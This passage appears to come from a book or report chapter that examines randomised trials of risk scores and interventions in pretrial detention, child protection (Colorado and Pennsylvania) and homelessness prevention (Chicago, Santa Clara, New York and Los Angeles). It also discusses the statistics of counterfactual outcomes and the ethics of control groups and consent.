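Ben-Michael and colleagues' main analysis assigns no loss to a correct detention. It could therefore count months in jail as a success for a person whom the police would otherwise have arrested for a minor offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial research in 2025 covers broad array of system practices* describes cases in which prosecutors successfully asked for detention. In 37% of them, prosecutors later dropped the charges, after the person had spent a median of 120 days in custody. Longer detention is also associated with a higher risk of conviction, although people facing stronger evidence may be both held longer and convicted more often. A conviction then becomes part of the criminal history that the PSA uses to calculate the person's next score.

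Releasing people may also help them stay out of trouble. Harris County (Houston), Texas, cut the share of people arrested for misdemeanours who had to post a cash bond from over 85% in 2015 to about 14%. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety* reports that more people were able to keep their jobs and housing, and that convictions fell. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this the change in bail caused. If people lose their jobs because they were jailed, and some then turn to crime, detention creates the harmed group, and a method that uses only Y0 will miss that harm.

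An analyst can easily correct part of this by assigning a loss k to each correct detention, because the trial shows how many more of them there were. In the example of 1,000 cases, the change in loss becomes −10 − 30ℓ + 10k. If a needless detention is as bad as a missed arrest and a correct detention is half as bad, the score's benefit falls from 40 to 35. If a correct detention were as bad as a needless one, the benefit would fall to 30.

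## Child-protection scores in Colorado and Pennsylvania: what two trials found

The court trials in Wisconsin and Utah randomised whether judges received a score and left every decision to them, but the trials mainly counted arrests, which depend partly on whom the police watch. A trial in Colorado used the same kind of design for child protection and measured outcomes with hospital records, which the child-protection agency doesn't write. Trials of similar scores in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, and Douglas County, Colorado, are harder to interpret.

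### Morning meetings with and without a score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the main Colorado trial, which ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of the state's largest counties. When someone reports a child, a hotline worker records the allegation. Unless the report is an emergency, a team of about six social workers discusses it the next weekday morning and decides whether to send an investigator. Teams investigated about 30% of reports. Some of the other families got a visitor or an offer of voluntary services, while the rest were not contacted and often never learned they had been reported.

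Vaithianathan's group, which also built the Allegheny tool, supplied a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. That risk was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Social workers could look up nearly all of the same information themselves.

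The software randomly showed the score for some households and hid it for others. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children, 2,583 whose score was shown and 2,098 whose score was hidden. Teams wrote down the score for at least 73% of the children whose score they could see.

The hidden scores also served as a silent test of the kind New Zealand cancelled. Among the children whose scores nobody saw, those with higher scores were later removed from home more often and had a greater number of worrying hospital visits.

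Random assignment went wrong in two ways. The developers' software overwrote the status of 238 children, so the researchers excluded them. A later correction made large sibling groups without a recorded mother more likely to get the score, so the researchers adjusted for the number of siblings. After these changes, the two groups looked alike on 25 recorded characteristics.

### Why the researchers used hospital records

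The agency's own records would have been a poor measure of harm. As in Allegheny, an investigation can lead to more reports even when the danger to the child hasn't changed. Removal would be an even worse measure, because the tool predicts removal, and a team that trusted the score could make the prediction come true by removing the child.

Grimon and Mills obtained records from hospitals across Colorado, so they could follow children who moved elsewhere in the state. They built a harm index from counts of six kinds of visit. They converted each child's counts to standard deviations from the average, averaged the six, and rescaled the result. They excluded visits in the first 30 days after a report, because an investigator might send a child to a doctor for an old injury.

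Hospital records miss emotional abuse and injuries that parents hide, and they include many ordinary accidents. These faults would distort an estimate of the tool's accuracy, but they matter less in a trial because they affect both groups equally. They would distort the comparison only if the score changed how often families went to hospital for the same injury, for example if parents under investigation avoided doctors for fear of another report.

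The two groups had almost the same total number of visits, and low-priority visits did not fall, which is some reassurance. But the margin of error on total visits is about 23% either way, and cancer visits, which the score should not affect, were too rare to be a useful check.

### Fewer injuries, with a wide margin of error

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
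|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority, such as emergencies | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Deliberate injury, including self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. None of the six results has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, just below the threshold. For comparison, children whom the authorities placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the other children.

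All six kinds of visit became less common, but the declines are not independent evidence because the kinds overlap. For example, a child who arrives by ambulance with a broken arm counts under at least two of them. The researchers chose the outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. Four other methods gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

A small number of children account for much of the difference. About 31 children in the group without the score were in the worst 1% on the harm index, compared with about 16 in the group with it, even though that group was larger. The p-value was 0.004, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. Children in the worst 1% scored between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average. One child at 29 would raise the average of the group without the score by 0.014, more than a quarter of the trial's effect. When the researchers recorded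 only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the fall in the index was 0.038 and no longer statistically significant.

The estimated effect on injuries has shrunk between drafts. In January 2025, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall, based on the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. They had a good reason to use this group, since these children had longer to show any benefit before the county opened the score to everyone. But they had not registered that choice in advance, so in the February 2026 version they used all 4,681 children and estimated a 21% fall, with a margin of error from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. They also added drug and alcohol visits to the index, which previously had five parts.

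### Testing whether teams chose better

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they saw the score, so if the score protected children through investigations, it must have changed which children the teams chose. The researchers tested this by comparing the uninvestigated children in the two groups.

Y0 is what would happen to a child if nobody investigated. Suppose each group has 100 children, M of whom would be injured without an investigation.

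| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries among the 70 not investigated | 14 | 11 | −3 |
| Investigated children who would otherwise have had an injury | M − 14 | M − 11 | +3 |

M is unknown because investigations may have prevented some injuries, but it cancels out as it did in the bail trials. The three injuries missing from the first row must belong to children whom the teams with the score investigated instead. The score improved both counterfactual precision and counterfactual recall, although we can't calculate the level of either.

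In the trial, the children whom teams did not investigate had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. Teams investigated three children for every seven they didn't, so the children investigated by teams that saw the score must have been about 0.14 standard deviations riskier than those investigated by teams that didn't. The result is significant only at the 10% level.

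This reasoning also assumes that the score had no effect on the children whom teams chose not to investigate. But 42% of the children in the trial came back on a later report, and the team at the next meeting saw the score only if the first team had. The score could have reduced injuries by improving these later decisions, which would make the first team's choices look better than they were. The researchers got a similar but less precise result from children whom no team investigated at any point in the trial, though the score may have influenced which children remained in that group.

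The investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score and on 6% when it hadn't. This difference is significant at the 5% level and doesn't depend on hospital records.

The targeting result still seems too small to explain the whole fall in harm. In the example, the score moves three injuries per 100 children into the investigated group, so investigations can prevent at most three more. By the same calculation, better targeting could have lowered the trial's harm index by at most 70% of 0.06, or 0.042, and by only 0.021 if investigations prevent half of the harm they are aimed at. The index fell by 0.05. Grimon and Mills judge that targeting could account for the entire reduction, but that would require investigations to be almost perfectly effective. More likely, chance made the overall effect look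 too large or the targeting effect too small, or the score also helped in some other way.

### Why high scorers did not get more investigations

Teams investigated high scorers about as often as low scorers, whether or not they saw the score, although one would expect the score to help by directing them to the children with the highest numbers. An earlier draft reported that seeing the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high scorers. Grimon and Mills traced this result to 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and they now exclude those children. This doesn't explain the change from 29% to 21%, because the January 2025 draft had already excluded them.

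The researchers attribute the pattern partly to state law. Colorado requires an investigation for some allegations, whatever the family's history, and forbids one when the report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. Many high scorers had also been investigated recently, so another investigation might achieve little. The researchers think that with the score, workers no longer had to piece together a family's past and could concentrate on what the caller had just said.

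The notes from the meetings give this some support. Teams with the score were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior" that place a concern in time. Nearly all of the reduction in harm occurred in complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in the notes.

The results could also mean that the number matters little and that seeing a score reminds the team to discuss the family's history. Grimon and Mills can't rule this out. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, workers looked for it and found that the system had none. These children did no better than the group assigned to have no score, which suggests that looking isn't enough, but there were too few of them to detect an effect of the size the trial found. Adding a third group of teams with a written reminder and no score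 would separate the two explanations. If the reminder worked as well as the score, a county could have the benefit without building a predictive model.

Services other than investigations are another possibility. Teams can refer a family to the police or to community support, and the records don't include some kinds of help, such as services paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers found little sign that the score changed the services they could observe.

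### Black children in the trial

When teams did not see the score, they were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other children with similarly low scores. The gap was about 43 percentage points in the main regression, and it almost disappeared when teams saw the score. That would be a large improvement, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and splitting them by score and trial group left as few as 23 in some cells. Because a team makes one decision for a whole household, one family with three children could shift the investigation rate in such a cell by 13 points.

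The result is statistically significant when the researchers divide children into high and low scorers, but not in the analysis they registered in advance, which uses the full range of scores from 1 to 20. Among Black children at all scores, investigations fell by 13 points, which is also within the margin of error. The direction is encouraging, especially since the Michigan study found unequal treatment of children at similar risk, but a county with more Black children would have to repeat the test.

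Evidence that the score narrowed gaps in harm has weakened since the first drafts. When teams lacked the score, Black children, Hispanic children, low-income children and girls each had a higher harm index than other children. The estimated gaps were 55% to 82% smaller when teams had the score, but none of the four reductions is statistically significant. The January 2025 draft reported a p-value below 0.001 for a joint test of all four, but the researchers withdrew that result after finding that a command in their statistical software had mishandled the calculation.

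### What would the score have done alone?

The trial had no group in which the score made the decisions. State law would not have allowed it, and the software couldn't score emergencies or many overnight reports in time. Grimon and Mills therefore estimate how the score would have done on its own, using the children whose teams worked without it. They rank these children by score, suppose the top 30% were investigated, and compare that group with the teams' actual choices.

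Teams investigated about 30% of children at every level of risk, so we can work out roughly how often the two lists would agree.

| Per 100 children | On the score's list | Not on the score's list |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 9: outcome known | 21: assumed to do no worse without an investigation |
| Team did not investigate | 21: assumed to benefit from an investigation | 49: outcome known |

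The outcomes for 42 of the 100 children therefore rest on assumptions. For the 21 children whom only the team chose, the researchers assume that the investigations had no benefit, which favours the score. For the 21 whom only the score chose, they try a range of possible benefits, up to preventing all of a child's harmful visits.

Even with this advantage, the score alone did no better than teams that could see it, unless an investigation reduces harm by about one standard deviation, which is twice the difference between children in foster care and other children. At smaller benefits, the teams did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

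The estimate gives a county good reason not to replace its teams' decisions with this score. It is much weaker evidence about algorithms in general, because this one ignored the allegation, which teams must consider by law. The researchers also tested a hypothetical rule that picks the 30% of children who turned out to suffer the most harm. It beat the teams only if investigations reduce harm by more than half a standard deviation. A better model might therefore improve on the teams' decisions, but only if investigations are effective enough.

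Conclusions about who would be investigated are firmer because they require only a ranking of the children. Selecting families by score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than teams did without the score.

A county could instead require teams to investigate the highest scorers, much as Allegheny's default does. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team hadn't seen the score, but only 0.1 above when it had (p = 0.07 for the difference). A mandatory rule might have helped the teams that hadn't seen the scores, but the teams that had seen them had already found most of the children it would have caught.

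### Northampton County: more placements and fewer reports

In Pennsylvania, supervisors did act on the highest scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw the usual records, either with or without a risk score. The score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and there was no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

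The fall in reports is good news only if children were safer. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might report, so placement can reduce reports by itself. Suppose 40% of high-risk children left at home have a new report within a year, compared with 10% of those in foster care, and using the score raises placements from 10 to 20 per 100 high-risk children. The number of children with a new report would then fall from 37 to 34 per 100 through the added placements alone.

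| Per 100 high-risk children | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| New reports about children at home | 36 | 32 |
| New reports about children in foster care | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 34 |

Reports fall by three even if supervisors chose the ten extra names at random. Each prevented report counts equally as an improvement, whether it would have described real abuse, in which case the placement protected a child, or would have been a false alarm, in which case the county separated a family unnecessarily.

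Baron and colleagues conclude that algorithms can improve targeting while supervisors keep their discretion. The fall in reports supports that conclusion only if it is larger than the extra placements alone would produce. One test is whether reports also fell for lower-risk children, whose placements hardly changed. If they did, placement can't be the reason. Another is to use hospital records, as in Colorado, since a foster child can still go to hospital. The extra services could also hide part of the benefit, since contact with professionals tends to lead to more reports.

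If a score predicts placement, as the Colorado one does, extra placements prompted by the score also inflate its measured accuracy. The Colorado trial found no detectable change in removals, but it was not precise enough to rule out a large one.

Reports were a less sensitive measure in Colorado, and the score would have appeared to have no effect if judged by them alone. Reports fell by 5% with the score, well within the margin of error. Those from the police fell by 12.5% and those from school staff and other educators rose by 7.6%, but neither change was significant.

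### Douglas County: too few changed decisions to measure

A study of this kind can easily fail to give an answer, as an earlier trial did. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, the Colorado county introduced its tool through a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019. The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted placement in foster care. The county randomised the teams, so that only some meetings had access to the score.

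Grimon and Mills point out the weakness of this design: most reports concern families who have been reported before, and each new report could go to a different kind of team. If half the teams have the score, a child whose first report goes to a team without it has a 75% chance that at least one of two later reports will go to a team with it. The two groups of children therefore receive increasingly similar treatment, and any difference in their later health shrinks. The later Colorado trial avoided this by keeping each household's status fixed.

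Even the effect on a single decision may have been too small to detect. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team discussions of 207 reports, some with the score and some without. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Workers weren't opposed to the tool in principle, but they paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool gave too much weight to the past and didn't account for the present situation.

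A trial needs more than 8,000 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a score's effect if the score raises investigations from 30 to 32 per 100 reports. Eiermann and colleagues describe the full trial's effects as unexpectedly modest, and suggest that such tools can achieve only so much because workers tend to discount unhelpful scores. Colorado's larger effect on health is still possible if the few decisions that change are the right ones, since about 20 fewer children in the worst 1% would account for much of it. But the Douglas transcripts make it harder to believe that a score transforms a team's judgement.

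Any effect of the scores may also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose software could show scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived, and found that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports, while high-risk reports were unaffected. The difference was small and shrank over time. In the Colorado trial, the reduction in harm was similar for children who entered in the first three quarters of the sample and absent in the last. Grimon and Mills suggest that the last group had too little time to show a benefit. That is plausible, but the trial ended after 17 months, so it can't rule out that the teams had begun to ignore the score.

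## Homelessness prevention: lotteries for scarce help and their ethical limits

Trials of homelessness prevention randomise the help itself, whereas the Colorado and Pennsylvania trials randomised a score and left staff to decide who received services. A household that has fallen behind on the rent asks an agency for money, and a computer picks at random whether the agency offers any. In this section the intervention is that help, and Y0 is whether the household would become homeless without it.

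### Most people who ask would have stayed housed

Prevention programmes can nearly always report a high success rate. A researcher quoted by LAist, a Los Angeles news site, says that 90% of people complete the county's programme and are still housed. WNYC's *Council Members Call Homeless Experiment Unethical* reported New York City's boast that 90% of families in its Homebase programme stay out of shelters. But in a trial that randomly denied Homebase to some families, about 85% of those denied also spent no nights in a city shelter over the next 27 months.

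The share who would become homeless can be much smaller. *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) cites a Chicago study in which only about 2% of eligible people who asked for money and didn't get it entered a shelter within six months. If an agency treats a request for help as a prediction of homelessness, the counterfactual precision of that prediction in the Chicago study is about 2%. The National Alliance to End Homelessness, an American advocacy group, argued in 2020 that prevention is ineffective for this reason. Payments might also replace help that relatives would have given.

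A prevention programme may be worth its cost even if its predictions have low precision. Suppose 4 of every 100 recipients would become homeless without help, and a payment prevents this for 3 of them. The other 97 payments don't prevent homelessness. To judge whether the programme is worth its cost, an agency needs to know what happens to similar people who don't get the money.

### Chicago: callers who rang on the wrong day

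Chicago residents in a housing crisis can ring the Homelessness Prevention Call Center, which is connected to agencies that give emergency grants. Those agencies run out of money at unpredictable times. LEO, a poverty research lab at the University of Notre Dame, explains that this effectively randomises callers, because some ring when money is available and others when it isn't.

In *The impact of homelessness prevention programs on homelessness*, Evans, Sullivan and Wallskog (2016) studied 4,448 people who sought help from 2010 to 2012. Those who called when agencies had money were 76% less likely to enter a shelter than those who called when agencies had none. Since 2.1% of the second group entered a shelter, that is about 16 fewer shelter entries per 1,000 people. The researchers estimated that keeping one person out of homelessness cost $10,300 and produced more than $20,000 in benefits.

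The study did not withhold help from anyone, because the agencies would have run out of money anyway. Its weakness is that help was not assigned by lottery. If well-organised callers learned when new grants arrived, they would be over-represented on the days when money was available, and some of the 76% would be due to differences between callers rather than the help they received.

When a state funding shortage later threatened the call centre, LEO researchers and Catholic Charities helped other callers by using the findings to defend its budget.

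### Why rare outcomes need large trials

Homelessness is rare even among people who ask for help, so a trial needs many participants to detect a change. If r0 is the rate without help and r1 the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

n = 7.85 × [r0(1 − r0) + r1(1 − r1)] / (r0 − r1)²

This formula uses 7.85 where the earlier one for hospital readmissions used 3.84, which gave only a 50% chance of detecting the effect. For a fall from 4% to 2%, n is 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

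| Homeless without help | Homeless with help | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1.2% | 0.6% | 3,900 |

The help halves the risk in every row. These figures also assume that everyone offered help takes it and that nobody in the other group finds it elsewhere. If an offer raises the share of people who get help by only 50 percentage points, a drop from 4% to 2% among those who get it becomes a drop from 4% to 3% in the whole group, and the trial needs about 5,300 people per group.

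A larger trial also turns more people away. In a control group of 1,140, about 23 people become homeless who would have avoided it with help. If the agency spends the same money on other people instead, the trial changes who becomes homeless without increasing the number. If the agency could have helped everyone, the trial causes about 23 cases of homelessness.

### Santa Clara County: a lottery for the middle scores

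Phillips and Sullivan worked with a programme in Santa Clara County, California, that paid overdue rent for people at risk of losing their homes. Staff scored each applicant from 0 to 29 with a questionnaire about housing history, money, family and health. People who scored above 13 could always get a payment, and people below 8 never could. Applicants who scored between 8 and 13 outnumbered the grants available to them, so a computer chose recipients by lottery from July 2019 to December 2020.

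Of 6,794 people who sought help, 3,039 scored in the middle range. The researchers excluded those who seemed eligible for another programme, arrived after the month's grants had run out or declined to take part. They randomised the remaining 1,263. People who lost the lottery still received case management and advice on finding housing.

| People who enrolled before March 2020 | Lost the lottery | Won the lottery |
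|---|---|---|
| Received a grant within three months | 12% | 68% |
| Homeless within six months | 4.1% | 0.9% |

The effect is 3.8 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the odds of winning between months and agencies, but that is probably too large. It would mean that the offer prevented 93% of homelessness, even though a third of lottery winners never received a grant. The raw fall of 3.2 points, or 78%, is easier to believe and close to the Chicago figure.

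After March 2020, only 1.2% of the people who lost the lottery became homeless, probably because of eviction bans and emergency pandemic aid. The researchers couldn't detect an effect in this period, but detecting even a halving of that rate would have taken 3,900 people per group.

Each offer cost about $2,140 in grants and staff time, or roughly $56,000 for every person kept out of homelessness within six months. Phillips and Sullivan still estimate benefits of $2.47 for each dollar of net cost. More than half of those benefits come from a reduction in violent crime, which they inferred from earlier research rather than measured. Most of the rest is the cash itself, which is worth something even to people who would have kept their homes anyway. Without these two items, the benefits fall to about 12 cents per dollar.

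Researchers can also measure the questionnaire's accuracy from homelessness among people who lost the lottery, but only for middle scores. Nobody who scored above 13 entered the lottery, so their outcomes without help (Y0) are unknown. From past records, the researchers predicted a 3.9% risk of homelessness for people above 13 and 2.2% for those in the lottery range. The questionnaire therefore ranks people in roughly the right order but separates higher-risk from lower-risk people poorly.

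### The dispute over Homebase

New York's Homebase centres offer at-risk families case management, legal referrals, mediation with landlords and some money for arrears. In 2010 the city's Department of Homeless Services let researchers assign 415 eligible applicants at random, about half to Homebase and half to a control group. According to WNYC, the city barred the control group from Homebase for two years and gave them a list of other organisations to try.

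The *Daily News* reported on the trial that autumn, while the exclusion was in force. Donovan, in *The Ongoing Business of Harm and Neglect*, called the trial "draconian" and complained that it divided families into haves and have-nots. Markee (2010), of the Coalition for the Homeless, listed questions the city hadn't answered and reported calls to halt the trial and help the 200 families immediately. In December, City Council members clashed with Seth Diamond, the commissioner for homeless services, over the trial's ethics (Morrissey, *City Council Members Question Ethics of DHS Study*, 2010).

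Diamond's defence was that nobody could tell from existing data whether prevention worked. He was right, because the 90% success rate didn't show how many people would have avoided homelessness without help. But the city had weakened its case by advertising that figure.

Scarcity is another possible defence of the trial. If Homebase had fewer places than qualified families, and gave the control group's places to other families, the trial changed only which families missed out.

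The city let the trial finish. Rolston, Geyer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Homebase Community Prevention Program*, analysed the 295 families with children.

| Over 27 months | Offered Homebase | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average nights in a city shelter | 9.6 | 32.2 |
| Spent at least one night in a shelter | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Applied for shelter | 9.3% | 18.2% |

The results favour Homebase, but they depend on about 12 families entering shelters in one group and 21 in the other. By the formula above, detecting a difference of that size would take about 370 families per group, more than twice as many as the trial analysed. The researchers also used a lenient test, checking only for a reduction in shelter use and accepting a one-in-ten chance of a false positive. Neither the difference in nights nor the difference in shelter entry would have been significant in a conventional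 two-sided test at the 5% level, though the difference in nights would have come close.

In a press release from the NYC Department of Homeless Services, Rolston praised the city's courage and said that the savings exceeded the cost. Coalition for the Homeless' *Bloomberg Officials Tout Meager Findings of Prevention Study* mocked the savings, which came to $140 per family before counting nearly $600,000 for the study. The $140 is the difference between $2,375 saved on shelters and $2,235 spent on Homebase. Given the researchers' 90% margin of error for nights in shelter, the result could be anything from a loss of about $1,900 per family to a gain of about $2,100.

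If the estimate is right, about nine control families entered shelters because they lost the draw, and perhaps nine other families avoided shelter because they got the program places instead. The city could defend that exchange only if it filled those places.

### Los Angeles: choosing people who haven't asked

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit seeks out people at high risk of homelessness before they apply for help. It finds them with a model that the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built from county records on health care, benefits, arrests and homelessness services. Staff call some of them and offer several months of case management and flexible payments, which average $6,469. The county spends about $12,000 per household in all.

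California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* tested the model on records from 2019, before the programme existed. People on the list became homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate for all eligible people. Other prevention programmes served only 42 of the 10,672 people listed, so the recorded outcomes were close to Y0, the outcomes without help. Among people who became homeless, the list missed 56% of Black people and 63% to 65% of people in other racial and ethnic groups, so its counterfactual recall was between 35% and 44%, depending on the group.

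About one in four people on the Los Angeles list becomes homeless, according to LAist. That figure counts any sign of homelessness in benefit, health or homelessness records over 18 months, so it can't be compared directly with the 2% in Chicago or 4% in Santa Clara. If we count only shelter and street outreach, the rate among listed people in the programme's pilot who didn't enrol was about 6%. In Santa Clara, a broadly similar measure reached 7% within a year. The advantage of the Los Angeles list may therefore be that it finds people who wouldn't ask for help, rather than people at much higher risk.

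Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, compared 335 people who enrolled during the pilot with 1,285 whom staff tried to contact but who didn't enrol. They adjusted the second group's figures for recorded differences between the groups.

| Within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% |
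| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9%, not a significant difference |
| Arrest and jail booking | 8.1% | 13.9% |

Use of shelters and outreach was 71% lower among people who enrolled, and all recorded homelessness was 14% lower. The 71% figure is more likely to make headlines, but both gaps are a little over 4 percentage points. Neither shows that the programme works, because someone being evicted is hard to reach by phone and also likely to become homeless, and the records don't show the eviction. The gap in arrests should also be read with caution, because the people who enrolled already had fewer arrests before the programme contacted them.

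Blackwell and colleagues therefore tried something closer to the Michigan method. Managers had assigned people to case managers at random, apart from matching on family type and language, and people whose case manager enrolled a larger share of their assigned list did better. But case managers also deliver the services, and a good one might both enrol more people and help them more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of enrolment from the effect of having a better case manager.

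In February 2023 the county began a randomised trial. Staff phone people chosen at random from the list and never contact the others, but the researchers follow everyone through the records. About 65% of the people the county selects for outreach don't enrol. Results are due in 2027, and California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* lists the trial as ongoing.

The researchers planned to enrol about 1,000 people, which means selecting about 2,900. If 31% of the control group has some record of homelessness, and the control group is as large as the selected group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if enrolment lowers that rate by at least about 10 percentage points. Even with an unlimited control group, the reduction would need to be about 7 points, and the gap in the pilot was 4. Adjusting for people's records would help a little. A finding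 of no significant effect in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the programme fails.

### Uncertainty as a reason to experiment

Medical ethics usually requires equipoise before a trial, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better. If doctors know that a drug works, they shouldn't assign some patients to go without it.

*The ethics of public policy RCTs* (MacKay, 2018) adapts the idea to government programmes. It holds that every group in a policy trial must get something that experts either know to be better than the best proven policy or reasonably disagree about. The best proven policy must be one a government could morally and practically attain and sustain. Grants for every applicant may be the best policy in theory, but a county that can fund only half of them can't attain it.

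In 2010 there was good reason to be uncertain whether Homebase worked, because no randomised trial had tested it. By 2019 the Homebase trial and the Chicago study had both found that prevention reduced shelter use, so there was less uncertainty to justify the Santa Clara lottery. Some uncertainty remained because the earlier programmes had usually asked for proof of future income, and the Santa Clara lottery concentrated on people who couldn't provide it. The case for uncertainty is stronger in Los Angeles, because its programme costs several times as much per household and seeks out people who haven't asked for help and often have serious mental illness or addiction.

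### Does scarcity make a lottery fair?

California Policy Lab (2024) briefly justifies the Los Angeles trial by saying that the county selects people at random because demand exceeds capacity. Scarcity explains why the county has to turn people away, but not why it should choose them by chance.

A lottery is fair between people with equal claims. If an agency can tell that one applicant has an 8% risk of homelessness and another has 2%, their claims are unequal, and a lottery may give the money to the wrong person. This matters in Los Angeles, where the risk scores of people who enrolled in the pilot averaged 29 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 23, so some were at far greater risk than others. The county could have offered help in order of risk, as many agencies would. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) describes prevention programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area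 that use an assessment tool meant to direct money to people at highest risk.

A ranking by risk is only as accurate as the tool used to measure risk, and the people at highest risk may not benefit most from help. In Santa Clara, a gap of several points on the questionnaire corresponded to a small difference in risk, so ranking applicants who scored between 8 and 13 would have looked more principled than a lottery without being much fairer. The trial gave the county better grounds for ranking, because it found larger effects among people who had been homeless before and among households without children.

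Critics also ask who made the money scarce. The Coalition for the Homeless complained that the mayor was refusing to fund permanent housing aid while his officials praised the Homebase results. A university researcher can't raise a city's budget and may reasonably take it as given, but scarcity is a weaker excuse for the city, which sets that budget.

### Consent, and the rules on research

The Homebase researchers asked families for consent, but a family that refused couldn't get Homebase while the trial was enrolling. Rolston told the council that people could leave the research but "can't opt into the services". Families that refused could still use other city services.

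This looks unfair, and it is hard to avoid in a trial of this kind. If families who refused had got Homebase automatically, a sensible family would have refused, and the trial would have had no participants. If help was truly scarce, consent could have been more meaningful. The city could have put every eligible family through the same lottery and asked permission only to use the family's records, so that refusing would not have changed a family's chance of getting help.

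Los Angeles can't ask its control group anything without contacting them, and contact is the first step of the service. The city scores these people and tracks them without intervening, which puts them in a similar position to the babies in the New Zealand study that a minister cancelled.

American law permits much of this. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, covers federally funded research and institutions that agree to follow it. It exempts studies of public benefit or service programmes that a federal agency conducts or supports, including studies that change the level of payments, provided the agency lists them publicly before they begin. The exemption, which dates from 1983, depends on the study's purpose and sets no limit on what participants might lose.

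A city's own trial doesn't qualify without federal involvement. But if state or local officials run or approve a study of a public programme, an ethics board may waive consent when the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Michigan Medicine's lottery for phone calls was instead treated as outside the Common Rule, which applies only to projects designed to produce generalisable knowledge and so excludes work a hospital does to improve its own services.

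### When no control group is acceptable

Some harms are serious enough to rule out a control group, even if regulations would allow one. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, including many years after penicillin had become the standard cure, although the drug wasn't scarce and no one doubted that it worked. No one could justify a lottery to decide whether child protection workers visit a child in immediate danger, and the Colorado trial excluded emergencies.

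The harm of losing a lottery also depends on what other help is available. New York must by law shelter eligible homeless families, so a Homebase control family that lost its home could still get shelter. Losing a lottery for rent money is more dangerous in Santa Clara County, where 82% of the 9,706 homeless people counted on one night in January 2019 were unsheltered. The county limited the danger by giving rent money to the highest scorers without a draw and by sending anyone who had already lost their home to emergency services.

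### Do people object to the harm or to the experiment?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, suggest that part of the hostility to trials is unrelated to people being denied help. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, they described a decision such as how a hospital should remind doctors of safety precautions. Some participants rated one policy, others rated another, and others rated an experiment that randomly assigned people to the two policies. Participants often judged the experiment inappropriate, although they accepted either policy when an official imposed it on everyone.

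Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *The minimum mean paradox* that this pattern can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments, provided people rate an experiment by whichever of its policies they like least.

| Rating out of 5 | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The experiment has the lowest average, yet Ann and Ben each object to only one policy. The original team, Heck, Chabris and colleagues, tested this explanation in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (2020) by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. Some people objected to the experiment while accepting both policies, so the paradox can explain only part of the original finding.

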